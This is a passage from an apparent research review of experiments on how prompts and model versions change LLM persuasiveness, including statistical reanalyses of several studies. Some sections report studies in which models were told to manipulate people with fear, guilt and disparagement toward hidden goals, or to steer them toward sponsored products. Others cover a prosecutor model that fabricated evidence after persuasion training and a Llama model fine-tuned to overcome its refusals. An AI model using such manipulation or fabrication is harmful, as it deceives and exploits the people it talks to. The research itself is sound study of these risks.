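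The information prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect by 4.4 points. The standard errors are 1.2 points under the plain prompt and 1.1 under the information prompt, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.2² + 1.1²), or about 1.6 points. The reduction is 2.7 times that error. If the two prompts were equally good, a difference this large would appear less than 1% of the time. The experiment tested four models, and the probability that at least one would show such a difference by chance is about 3%. The calculation slightly overstates the error because both estimates subtract the same control group.

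GPT-5 needs a different calculation. The published averages for the November experiment are 20.4 points under the plain prompt and 11.0 under the information prompt, with standard errors of 4.0 and 2.9. The same formula gives a drop of 9.4 points with an interval from −19.1 to 0.3, which narrowly includes zero. But these standard errors are large mainly because GPT-5 was much more persuasive in some debates than in others. Both prompts faced the same four debates, so that variation shouldn't count against the comparison. It is better to compare the prompts within each debate and then average:

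| What GPT-5 argued | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Prompt gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the tuition policy | 25.9 | 19.1 | −6.8 |
| Against the tuition policy | 10.1 | 7.5 | −2.6 |
| For the higher minimum wage | 28.4 | 6.4 | −22.0 |
| Against the higher minimum wage | 18.1 | 9.9 | −8.2 |

The information prompt did worse in all four debates, as it had for GPT-4.1 on both issues in August. It did 8.2 points worse on a precision-weighted average. The extreme result on raising the minimum wage gets little weight in that average because few Americans in the sample opposed the increase, which makes the estimate imprecise.

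However, the standard errors for the individual debates may be too small. For Claude arguing against the higher minimum wage, the appendix gives a standard error of 1.5 points for both prompts combined, and 1.6 and 1.5 for the two prompts separately. Each prompt had only half the people, so its standard error should be larger than that. A more cautious estimate starts from the August experiment, which had about 1,000 people per combination of model and prompt and a standard error of about 1.6 points for each prompt gain. The November experiment had about 620 people per combination, so the standard error for each gain should be about 2.1 points.

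The table below uses that figure for November. The November prompt gains are averages of the gains within each debate, so they differ slightly from the gaps between the published effects in the previous two columns.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Prompt gain | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *August* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 | −2.6 to 4.0 |
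| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 | −1.4 to 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 | −7.6 to −1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 | −2.2 to 3.8 |
| *November* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +3.5 | −0.6 to 7.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −1.0 | −5.1 to 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −8.2 | −12.3 to −4.1 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.2 | −0.9 to 7.3 |

Only the two OpenAI models have intervals that exclude zero. Chen and colleagues write that the information prompt increases the persuasiveness of Claude and Grok, but on this measure those gains could be due to chance. With the smaller standard errors from the appendix, the November gains for Claude and Grok would just reach significance, so the conclusion for these models depends on which standard errors one trusts. The drop in GPT-5's persuasiveness is clear with either set.

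The prompt's effect also clearly depends on the model. In November, GPT-5's prompt gain was about 10 points below the average gain of the other three models, roughly four times the random error in that comparison. OpenAI's model had already stood out in August, and the same pattern appeared in November with a newer OpenAI model and more debates. This makes the difference less likely to be a chance result found by picking the most unusual model from a table.

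### What counting supporters leaves out

The figures so far miss anyone who moves from strong to mild opposition. Chen and colleagues also analyzed the full five-step scale, on which such a move counts as one step, and the information prompt looks better there. Calculated in the same way as before, its gains in steps are:

| Model | Prompt gain on the five-step scale | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
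| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.09 | 0.00 to 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.10 | −0.18 to −0.02 |
| Grok 4, August | +0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.17 | 0.06 to 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 | +0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | −0.20 | −0.30 to −0.09 |
| Grok 4, November | +0.14 | 0.03 to 0.24 |

All six estimates for models from other developers are positive, and several are hard to attribute to chance. Across those models, the information prompt raised the persuasive effect by an average of about 16% in August and 25% in November. The November figure is close to the British average.

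Leaving out OpenAI's models helps locate the disagreement between the two studies, but it is not a fair way to estimate how well a prompt works in general, because the models were excluded after they were seen to do badly. In the British experiments, the information prompt made GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 more persuasive, and GPT-4.5 gained the most. In the American experiments, the prompt made GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less persuasive. The two studies' results for other developers' models are broadly compatible.

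Averaged over all the models and both experiments, the information prompt's effect was about 0.04 steps, or 7%, larger than the plain prompt's, with an interval from about zero to 15%. Even on the full scale, the average gain was smaller than in the British study.

### What the conversations show

To find out why the prompts worked differently, Chen and colleagues analyzed 4,790 conversations from the November experiment in three stages:

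1. They gave GPT-5 mini small batches of conversations from two conditions, such as GPT-5 with each prompt, told it how persuasive each condition had been, and asked what might explain the difference.
2. They merged the explanations that kept recurring into ten strategies, such as asking personal questions, rebutting the user and citing named sources or numbers.
3. They had GPT-5.2 rate every conversation from 1 to 5 on each strategy, then tested which ratings went with larger changes of opinion.

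As intended, the information prompt raised the average rating for sources and numbers, from 1.8 to 4.8 for GPT-5, from 2.3 to 4.6 for Claude, from 2.2 to 4.8 for Grok and from 1.5 to 4.0 for Gemini. GPT-5 therefore followed the instruction at least as fully as the models that seem to have benefited from it.

Across conversations, however, the rating for sources and numbers had almost no relationship with opinion change. Calls to action, in which the model urges the person to do something outside the chat, such as phone a legislator or sign a petition, had the strongest positive relationship. Each extra rating point for calls to action went with 0.38 more steps of opinion change on the five-step scale. GPT-5 made the most calls to action under the plain prompt (average rating 1.8) and fewer under the information prompt (1.2). Multiplying that drop by 0.38 gives a loss of 0.23 steps, slightly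 more than GPT-5's estimated loss of 0.20.

This explanation seems incomplete, because the same arithmetic gives different answers for other strategies. Each additional rating point for rebutting the user was associated with 0.33 steps less opinion change. The information prompt lowered GPT-5's rating for rebuttal by about half a point, which should have made GPT-5 more persuasive by 0.17 steps.

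As with the British claim counts, the researchers assigned the prompts at random but not the strategies. A model may urge people to phone their representatives because those people have already changed their minds. In one example from the appendix, the chatbot does this after remarking that it and the participant are "on the same page". A model also has more reason to rebut people who keep resisting. In both cases the person's reaction influences the strategy, so the relationship would appear even if the strategy persuaded nobody. Chen and colleagues make the same point and describe the relationships as associations, not causes.

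The weak relationship between cited evidence and persuasion has the same limits, and it conflicts with some of the randomized results. The information prompt more than doubled the amount of sourced evidence in conversations with Claude and Grok, and both models persuaded better with it in November on the five-step scale. The rating also measures how prominent the evidence is, not the number of claims. Most conversations under the information prompt scored near the maximum of 5, so the rating could not distinguish a conversation with ten facts from one with thirty. The British researchers could make that distinction because they counted claims.

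A direct test would assign the strategies at random. For example, researchers could give GPT-5 the information prompt with and without an instruction to end on a call to action. If the instruction restored most of the lost persuasion, the missing call to action would be the likely cause of the loss.

### Why the British and American averages differ

Chen and colleagues suggest that their results may conflict with earlier work partly because they tested different models. None of their seven models appeared in the British study, and their own results show that the gain depends heavily on the model. They also point out that Lin and colleagues, who found in 2025 that facts matter, tested this by forbidding a model to use facts, which could have made it worse at conversation in general. This explanation doesn't apply to the British experiments, which used the same explicit information prompt.

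The age of the models can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 only two months after GPT-4.5, yet the information prompt hurt GPT-4.1 and helped GPT-4.5. The prompt also appears to have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

Part of the difference comes from how the two teams measured opinion. Counting only people who ended up on the model's side gives an average change of about −3%, while the full five-step scale gives about +7%. The British researchers used a scale from 0 to 100, which registers even smaller shifts. But a finer scale would not turn GPT-5's large loss into a gain, since it also lost on the five-step scale.

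The British study averaged over 707 political positions, so no single issue could influence its result much. The American study covered only two issues, the minimum wage and tuition, so its result may not apply as widely. Both issues have been in the news for years, and an instruction to lead with facts the user is unlikely to know may help less when people have already heard the main arguments. The American data neither support nor rule this out, because neither issue is obscure and the information prompt's slightly better performance on the minimum wage could be chance.

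Nationality alone can't explain why the same prompt made one model less persuasive but not the other, because the Americans who talked to GPT-5 came from the same population as those who talked to Claude. It could still be one factor, since Americans may respond differently to statistics or to a chatbot that cites studies.

The plain prompts are a more serious problem because the American prompts, unlike the British ones, differed in more than strategy. Only the plain prompt asked for brevity, and only the information prompt asked for concealment. In November, GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, compared with 562 to 769 for the other models, but the paper doesn't give these figures separately for each prompt. If GPT-5 wrote far longer replies without the request for brevity, the information prompt may have made it less persuasive because of their length rather than their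 facts. The request for concealment could also have affected how the model opened the conversation and how honest it seemed.

Comparing prompts that differ only in strategy would settle this. Testing GPT-5 with the British plain prompt could show whether the information strategy still makes it less persuasive. Until then, the American result shows only that this information prompt worked less well for GPT than this plain prompt, not that GPT-5 is less persuasive when it uses facts.

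### Changing minds and getting signatures

All the experiments described so far measured what people said they believed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (April 2026) also measured what they did, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A model tried to persuade each person to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address and completed the form. Participants also rated their support for the petition before and after the chat.

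The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and five models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some conversations used an information prompt about either the petition's subject or the organization behind it. Others used a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. The second experiment, in March 2026, had 9,950 responses and used GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 people.

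The information prompt about the petition's subject produced these effects relative to the control group:

| Outcome | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition, September (standard deviations) | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Signatures, September (points) | +12 | +13 |
| Signatures, March (points) | +16 | +20 |

In September the information prompt changed opinions almost three times as much as the random prompts, but produced no more signatures. In March it again ranked among the best strategies for changing opinions, but came last of the eight for signatures, at 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures, at 23.7 points, described all the other strategies to the model and let it choose. A prompt that had the model help people plan when and how they would act came second, at 21.2 points, and one that had it lead them through a series of small commitments came third,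 at 20.6.

The 7.5-point gap between the best and worst strategies is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 people per strategy, the standard error of the difference between any two is at most about 2.2 points. An overall test also rejects the hypothesis that all eight were equally effective (p = 0.002). Differences of a point or two among the middle strategies could easily be due to chance.

The best strategy won nearly 50% more signatures than the worst, a difference a campaign would care about. The researchers describe the choice of strategy as less important for signatures than for opinions, because the effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. That is right in relative terms, since some strategies hardly changed opinions at all.

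They also found no correlation across conditions between changing opinions and winning signatures, but this evidence is weaker than it may seem. The correlation was 0.05 over 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 over eight strategies in the second. With only eight points, the second figure is compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a strong positive one. The information prompt's poor results on signatures are better evidence, because they are based on random assignment and thousands of people.

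The effects on opinion came mostly from people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing came mostly from people who did. This suggests why information might help change opinions but not increase signing. Someone who already agrees doesn't need more evidence, but may need a reason to act now. This fits the distinction in politics between persuading opponents and getting supporters to turn out.

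The free-choice strategy's success also contrasts with the British results on opinions, where a prompt that let the model mix strategies did worse than the information prompt. The newer models may be better at choosing a strategy, or a bad choice may matter less when most strategies work about equally well. Because the newer experiments changed both the outcome and the models, they can't distinguish these explanations.

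Neither experiment used a plain prompt. In the second, every persuasive conversation used a specific strategy or a menu of strategies, so the results show how much the strategies differ but not whether any works better than simply asking the model to win a signature. The random prompts in the first experiment are the closest to a baseline, but they were also instructions on how to persuade.

### Telling a model to manipulate

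Prompts can also encourage methods that developers want their models to avoid. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested this for Google DeepMind with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as steering the person toward the riskier of two investment funds.

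One prompt told the model to pursue the goal with specific manipulative techniques. The other gave it the goal without the techniques and told it not to deceive the person or invent misinformation. A third group read cards with arguments for the same side instead of talking to a model.

The prompt had a large effect on the model's behavior. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative technique when the prompt asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when it did not. The most common techniques were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparagement of other people. The researchers used a language model to identify the techniques, after checking its judgments against human ones.

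The effect on participants was much less consistent. On public policy, both prompts outperformed the cards on most measures, but the manipulative prompt did not significantly outperform the other prompt on any measure. On investments, the manipulative prompt was better at strengthening views people already leaned toward, but not at reversing views or getting people to stake money. On supplements, it reversed more people's preferences than the other prompt did.

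These exceptions show that the instruction to manipulate sometimes worked. The lack of a significant difference elsewhere doesn't prove that the prompts were equally effective. Akbulut and colleagues sorted people by whether they had flipped to the other side or strengthened their view, which discards information about how far they moved and makes small differences harder to detect.

Some of the techniques may have made the conversations more persuasive and others less. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those that disparaged others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings tended to produce more. These are only correlations, and a model may turn to guilt when someone isn't persuaded, the same problem as with the calls to action in Chen and colleagues' analysis. If the techniques did cause these differences, a prompt that asks for all of them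 at once could change the conversation a great deal without changing its average effect much.

The milder prompt banned deception, so the experiment compared encouraging manipulation with restricting it, instead of comparing either with a plain prompt. Still, the American experiments with GPT-5 and this one with another model both show that a model can follow an instruction closely without becoming more persuasive.

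### Models released in 2026

The strongest evidence on how persuasive the 2026 models are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study compared several models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, with ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters, and found that the models were more persuasive than every group. In the experiments on political opinion, the researchers used a single strategy for every model, the information prompt, because it had worked best in the British study.

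That choice is reasonable for an experiment comparing AI and human persuaders, but it means the experiment doesn't show how much the prompt increased persuasion. It may also understate how persuasive some models can be. If GPT-5.4 responds to the information prompt as GPT-5 did, it would have been more persuasive with a plain prompt, and its advantage over the debaters would have been larger. The paper has no results that show whether GPT-5.4 responds this way.

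In one part of the study, the researchers did vary the instructions, telling the models to write messages about as short as the debaters'. They also had software delay each reply by about a minute and a half. Average message length fell from 294 words to 55, and fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), which brought them level with debaters who had received extra coaching.

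The loss is about 0.17 points for each claim removed, less than the 0.30 in the British study. This fits the earlier sign that extra claims add less when a conversation already contains many. But brevity and delay changed together, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the loss came from the prompt. The models also followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers had to reset the requested length every day to bring the average close to the debaters'.

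The result makes GPT-5's loss in the American experiments harder to explain by length alone. Short messages made models less persuasive here, but GPT-5 did better with the American plain prompt, which asked for concise replies. However, that request was much milder than a limit of about 50 words. Asking for concision may remove padding, while such a strict limit also removes arguments.

*A Thousand Faces* (2026), from October, compares a direct approach to persuasion with one that uses an explicit strategy, but its audience is language models playing people. The model DeepSeek wrote all the persuasive messages. When DeepSeek also played the audience, the strategic approach raised the success rate from about 20% to 37%. The gain was 24 percentage points with GPT-5 nano as the audience and 5 with Qwen.

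The same model wrote the messages each time, so the variation from 5 to 24 points comes from the simulated audience. A strategy's estimated value can therefore depend heavily on who, or what, receives the message. Simulations make it practical to test many prompts, but these results can't show whether the strategic approach would change more human minds.

No experiment with human participants appears to have compared a plain prompt with an engineered one on the models released later in 2026. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 are the newest models with direct estimates of how much an engineered prompt increases persuasion, and some of those estimates are positive while others are negative.

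## Do reported persuasion effects belong to the prompt or to the model?

A published persuasion effect comes from one version of a model following one prompt in one setting (the participants, issues, format and way of measuring opinion). The setting alone can change the effect a great deal. In Chen and colleagues' November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the same strategy for both sides, but had an effect of 26.2 points when it argued for the two policies and 11.8 when it argued against them. The other three models showed the same pattern. Because the models always argued against the participant's own view, different people heard each side, so the gap may come from those people or from the arguments available.

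Older and newer persuasion studies usually differ in model, prompt and setting all at once, so comparing their reported effects doesn't show which change was responsible for any difference. The GPT-3 studies used static messages, and some put worked examples in the prompt. The largest studies of 2025 used conversations, different prompts and different issues.

### What meta-analyses can separate

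*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It measured each gap with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled *g* was 0.02 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), so models and people were about equally persuasive on average. But about three-quarters of the variation in results came from real differences between studies rather than sampling error.

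Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model explained those differences by sorting the results into three families, with five results from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, four from GPT-4 models and three from Claude. The families did not differ significantly (p = 0.596), but with so few results, that is little evidence that the model doesn't matter. GPT-3 models did 0.06 worse than GPT-4 models, with an interval from 0.25 worse to 0.12 better.

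When Hölbling and colleagues also adjusted for format and subject, the order reversed, and GPT-3 models came out 0.22 ahead of GPT-4 models (p = 0.033). This doesn't establish that OpenAI's models got worse at persuasion, because the adjusted analysis estimates six quantities from 12 results. All the GPT-3 results come from static messages and all the Claude results from conversations. Only one study, on health, had GPT-4 write static messages, so the adjusted comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4 depends on that study. They warn that the analysis may overfit, which means its results may reflect quirks of a few studies rather than general patterns.

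The analysis has no variable for the prompt. Its GPT-3 family combines Bai and colleagues' plain requests, Goldstein and colleagues' prompts with three full examples, and messages that Karinshak and colleagues picked by hand. Any effect of these choices becomes part of the estimate for GPT-3. The human writers also vary, from amateurs to a public health agency to state-aligned propagandists, so a model can score better relative to humans just because it was compared with less persuasive writers.

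Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, built a system of AI agents that finds studies, extracts their statistics and pools them. In July 2026 it produced a second meta-analysis of the question, combining 20 results from eight studies into a *g* of 0.143 (95% interval 0.059 to 0.226), a small advantage for the models. Its evidence differed slightly from that of the first meta-analysis. It allowed comparisons with any message that a language model hadn't written, and it included only five of Hölbling and colleagues' seven studies. It also included a study of which messages people preferred, which Taherinezhad and colleagues count as an error.

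Both teams added the studies one at a time in order of date, and both pooled estimates rose. Taherinezhad and colleagues connect the rise to improving models. Hölbling and colleagues suggest that it may instead come from newer studies' greater use of conversation and personalization. Maier and Feuerriegel co-wrote both papers, so the two explanations come partly from the same researchers.

Neither rise is evidence about prompts. To test whether prompts had become more or less important, the analysts would have needed enough studies from different dates that compared a plain and an engineered prompt on the same model. The automated analysis compared results by model, subject, country, study design and publication status, but not by prompt. Subject made a significant difference (p = 0.004), with a *g* of −0.02 for health, 0.18 for politics and 0.33 for general persuasion. If a smaller share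 of later studies dealt with health, that alone could produce some of the rise.

### Prompts, updates and scale in one experiment

The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues avoid much of this problem, because they measured several changes with the same kind of participants and the same opinion scale:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of plain prompt | 2.3 |
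| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

The model update ranks ahead of the prompt here, but the order depends on the size of the change in each row. On the same fitted line, a hundredfold increase in computation would add 3.2 points instead of 1.6. The prompt row compares the best prompt with the plain one. Replacing the worst prompt, deep canvassing, with the best would add 3.8 points, slightly more than the model update.

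The figure for computation is also an average over different groups of models. Among open models that the researchers post-trained in the same way, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.8 points. Among models that developers post-trained with their own methods, the gain was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. By outside estimates, training GPT-4.5 took more than five times as much computation as training GPT-4o, and training Grok 3 took about 12 times as much, but both were less persuasive than the March version of GPT-4o.

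These gains are not shares of a whole either. In the third British experiment, the August version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.5 points under the other seven prompts, and the March version with the information prompt moved it by 15.4. There are two ways to account for the 6.9-point difference:

| Order of the changes | Credited to the prompt | Credited to the update |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt, then the model | 1.9 | 5.0 |
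| Change the model, then the prompt | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The update gets most of the credit if it is counted after the prompt, and slightly less than half if it is counted first. Both calculations are correct. The prompt added 1.7 points more on the newer version than on the older one, and that extra gain requires both changes, so assigning it to either one is arbitrary. The evidence for the extra gain is also borderline. Adding up the rows of the earlier table would have the same problem, and the rows probably overlap too, since prompts, updates and reward models all tended to increase the number of factual claims.

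In shopping, the choice of model seems to matter less. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested five frontier models that steered people toward sponsored products. Every kind of promotion worked. Even when the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote certain products and labeled those products as sponsored, 55.5% chose one. No two models differed significantly under any kind of promotion. However, the 55.5% figure has a standard error of 2.5 points, which implies about 400 people in that condition. If they were divided equally among the five models, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more between two models.

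### Training the same model in stages

Commercial updates change many things at once, and developers rarely disclose them all. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, changed the training of one small model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in known steps:

1. They trained it on text from conspiracy websites, mainly to overcome its remaining tendency to refuse persuasive requests.
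2. They trained it further on claims and arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion dataset.
3. They gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the argument that had moved its reader further.

The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Each person read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC, and rated their agreement before and after. Four groups read messages tailored to their personal profiles, and the fifth read neutral one-sentence statements.

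| Source of the text | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| Neutral statement | 0.056 |
| Llama after step 1 | 0.103 |
| Llama after step 2 | 0.178 |
| Llama after step 3 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

The training on arguments clearly helped (p = 0.006). Dalmiere and colleagues describe the improvement from 0.103 to 0.178 as 73%, but people who read a neutral sentence also moved by 0.056. If we subtract that, as other persuasion studies do, the effect more than doubles, from 0.046 to 0.122. The estimated gain from the third step was close to zero, but its interval, roughly −0.05 to 0.06, includes an improvement almost as large as that from the second step. The team did not preregister the study.

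Even here, training and prompt changed together. The model was prompted to give a helpful, truthful and honest opinion in the first step, and to write a more persuasive version of the user's text in the second. It may have learned from the arguments, from practice at following the second instruction, or from both. Giving each trained model both instructions would help separate these explanations.

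The GPT-4 results suggest that persuasiveness is not a fixed property of a model. Dalmiere and colleagues found GPT-4 no more persuasive than a neutral sentence, even though it had a persuasive prompt and each reader's profile. In the 2023 microtargeting experiment, generic messages by GPT-4 moved opinion by 6.2 points. The two studies used different prompts, issues and participants, so it is unclear which of these explains the gap.

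### Why a plain prompt gives a lower bound

A plain-prompt experiment estimates how persuasive a model is when someone asks it to persuade and gives no further advice. This is useful because many people will use models this way. It is weaker evidence of how models affect people who ask a chatbot an ordinary question, when nobody has told the model to change their minds.

The result is also a lower bound on what the model can do in that setting. If *C*(*m*) is the largest effect that any prompt could produce with model *m*, then

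*C*(*m*) ≥ *E*(*m*, plain),

because the plain prompt is one of the prompts available. An engineered prompt gives a lower bound for the same reason, and it may be a worse one. GPT-5 was far more persuasive with Chen and colleagues' plain prompt than with the information prompt, so a team that tested only the information prompt would have seriously underestimated what GPT-5 could do.

Testing many prompts and reporting the best brings the bound closer to *C*(*m*), but it introduces a bias, because scores are noisy and the highest one is usually due partly to luck. Researchers should therefore test the winning prompt again on new participants before using its result.

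Neither these results nor the estimate of 15.9 points for the best combination of conditions in the British experiments is an upper limit. Hackenburg and colleagues describe even the reward model's gain as probably a lower bound, since it chose only among replies written under the same prompt. Choosing between prompts as well would have given it more options.

Training can make a model much more persuasive than its initial performance would suggest, at least with an artificial audience. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models act as prosecutors in historical London criminal cases, with a larger model as the juror. They trained the prosecutors with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for raising the juror's estimated probability of conviction. When the juror started at 0.1, the smallest prosecutor raised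 the probability by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 after 100 training steps, close to the maximum possible increase of 0.9.

The trained prosecutor also invented more evidence, making over six fabricated claims per case instead of about one. Wei and colleagues did not test it on people, who might be harder to convince. The experiment shows that the untrained model's strategy was far from the best one for persuading that juror, but it gives little evidence of how much a human juror's view would change.

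The same caution applies to comparisons between AI and human experts. Before their 2026 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round elimination tournament over three weeks to find exceptional human persuaders. All the models used a single information prompt, which had been selected much less thoroughly than the humans.

Persuasion could still have a real ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories that people can be persuaded only so far. They also question whether many people would choose to have long political conversations with a chatbot outside a paid survey. If few would, a campaign could achieve less than the lower bound estimated from a survey.

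### Searching for prompts automatically

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in these experiments by hand, usually from theories of human persuasion. Those theories may not suggest the best instructions for a language model. An automatic search could try many more prompts and keep the ones that work, including some that nobody would have thought to write.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a search of this kind. It starts with 35 short handwritten prompts in seven categories, such as logic and social proof. The software repeatedly removes weak performers within each category, which prevents one style from taking over. As a check, it instead removes the strongest performers in a category called "Inept Persuasion". However, the search selects prompts that win debates, and these may not change a reader's opinion.

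Some systems choose a strategy automatically while people use them. In their survey, Noels and colleagues describe one that responds to the user's feedback by changing the model's instruction during a conversation, for example from logical to emotional appeals. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic selection with 54 people, who received daily messages about physical activity for four weeks. In some conditions, a program called a bandit tried different behavior-change techniques and increasingly used the ones that seemed to work, while a language model wrote the messages.

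Participants found messages by language models more helpful than prewritten templates. Adding a bandit algorithm to select techniques made no detectable difference, even though it led the model to try several techniques instead of relying heavily on one. The study was small and measured perceived helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether automatic selection would change more opinions.

No published experiment appears to have searched automatically for persuasive prompts and then measured how much the best ones change people's opinions. One likely reason is the cost of recruiting enough participants. Chen and colleagues' August experiment used about 1,000 people for each combination of model and prompt and still had a standard error of 1.1 to 1.2 points. Testing 100 prompts with that precision would take about 100,000 people. It would be cheaper to select a few prompts using a simulated audience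 or a reward model, then test only those on people. Until someone tries such a search, the small gains from handwritten prompts are weak evidence that much better prompts don't exist.

### Does the effect belong to the pair?

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, question whether researchers can say what their intervention is. In a traditional experiment, everyone in a group reads the same leaflet. In the conspiracy dialogues, GPT-4 generated 1.4 million words from one short prompt, and the text was different for every participant. The intervention could be the prompt, the model, the course of the conversation, or something the participant and the model produce together. Wardle and colleagues suggest that an apparently stable intervention may emerge from the combination of model and prompt.

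As evidence, they report that GPT-4 often used techniques from motivational interviewing, such as open questions and summaries of what the person had said, although the prompt never mentioned them. But the prompt did ask for a conversation in which people could reflect on their beliefs, and for arguments that started from their own reasoning, which makes the result less surprising. It is unclear how much these techniques contributed to persuasion, because the dialogues stopped persuading people when a later prompt ruled out counterevidence. Two combinations of model and prompt can produce very different conversations and still be equally persuasive.

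Chen and colleagues provide better evidence for the idea because they measured persuasion and randomly assigned both the model and the prompt. They conclude that Claude is the most persuasive model and Grok the least, but this ranking averages over the two prompts. In November, GPT-5 had the highest estimate of the four models under the plain prompt and the lowest under the information prompt. The estimates are imprecise, so GPT-5's lead over Claude under the plain prompt could be due to chance. Its low position under the information prompt is harder to attribute to chance, because that prompt clearly reduced its effect.

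A simple calculation shows how much of the variation depends on the pairing. Each of the eight combinations in November has an effect that can be written as

effect = overall average + model part + prompt part + pairing part.

The model part is a model's average over both prompts minus the overall average, and the prompt part is a prompt's average over the models minus the overall average. The pairing part is the rest of a combination's difference from the overall average. Each part's contribution to the total variation is the sum of its squares over the eight combinations. The pairing accounts for about half of the variation, the model for slightly less, and the prompt for 4%. Some of this variation is random error.

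The 4% can understate how much prompts matter, because an instruction that helps some models and hurts others has a small average effect. Most of its influence appears in the pairing part. The percentages, and therefore the answer to this section's question, also depend on which models are tested. Without GPT-5, which is unusual, the model part would account for almost 80% and the pairing for about 16%. A different set of prompts could also change the answer.

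Wardle and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their full prompts, system instructions and model versions, specify the prompts in advance, and check their results with other prompts and models where possible. The last recommendation matters most for deciding whether an effect comes from the prompt or the model. Publishing the prompt lets others repeat the experiment, but the effect has been shown only for that combination of prompt and model until someone changes one and keeps the other fixed.

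### How large a test would have to be

To find out whether a prompt gain is smaller for a newer model than for an older one, researchers have to test each model with both prompts and estimate the interaction, *G*(newer) − *G*(older). Suppose that each of the four effects has a standard error of 1.2 points, as in Chen and colleagues' August experiment. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of the interaction is √(4 × 1.2²) = 2.4 points, or slightly less if the groups share a control group.

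With a standard error of 2.4 points, a change has to be at least about 4.7 points to be statistically significant. An experiment of this size would have about a 13% chance of detecting a 2-point fall in the prompt gain, and about a 24% chance of detecting a 3-point fall. The information prompt's whole gain in the British study was only 2.3 points, so the experiment would usually fail to detect a loss of the entire gain.

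A change of this size can easily appear even when the model is nominally the same. Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 in both experiments, and by the published averages its prompt gain rose 2.5 points, from 0.8 in August to 3.3 in November. The difference is within random error, and the November experiment also covered more debates. If the November model had been called Grok 5, the rise might have been taken as evidence that newer models benefit more from prompts.

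To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, an experiment needs a standard error no larger than about 1/2.8 of the change. Detecting the complete loss of a 2.3-point gain would take about 34,000 people across the four groups, with almost nine times as many in each group as in the August experiment. Detecting the loss of half that gain would take four times as many people, or nearly 140,000.

A finer measure of opinion than Chen and colleagues' count of supporters would reduce these numbers. On the British scale from 0 to 100, the prompt gain in the large set of GPT-4o conversations had a standard error of only 0.4 points. If a second model's gain were measured just as precisely, the difference between the two models' gains would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, small enough to detect a fall of 1.6 points reliably.

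An experiment with only one wording of each prompt would show only how the models responded to those two texts, however many people took part. Researchers could instead write ten versions of the plain prompt and ten of the engineered one, divide the same participants among them, and see whether the change held across wordings. They would also need to test both models at the same time, before the developer withdraws the older one.
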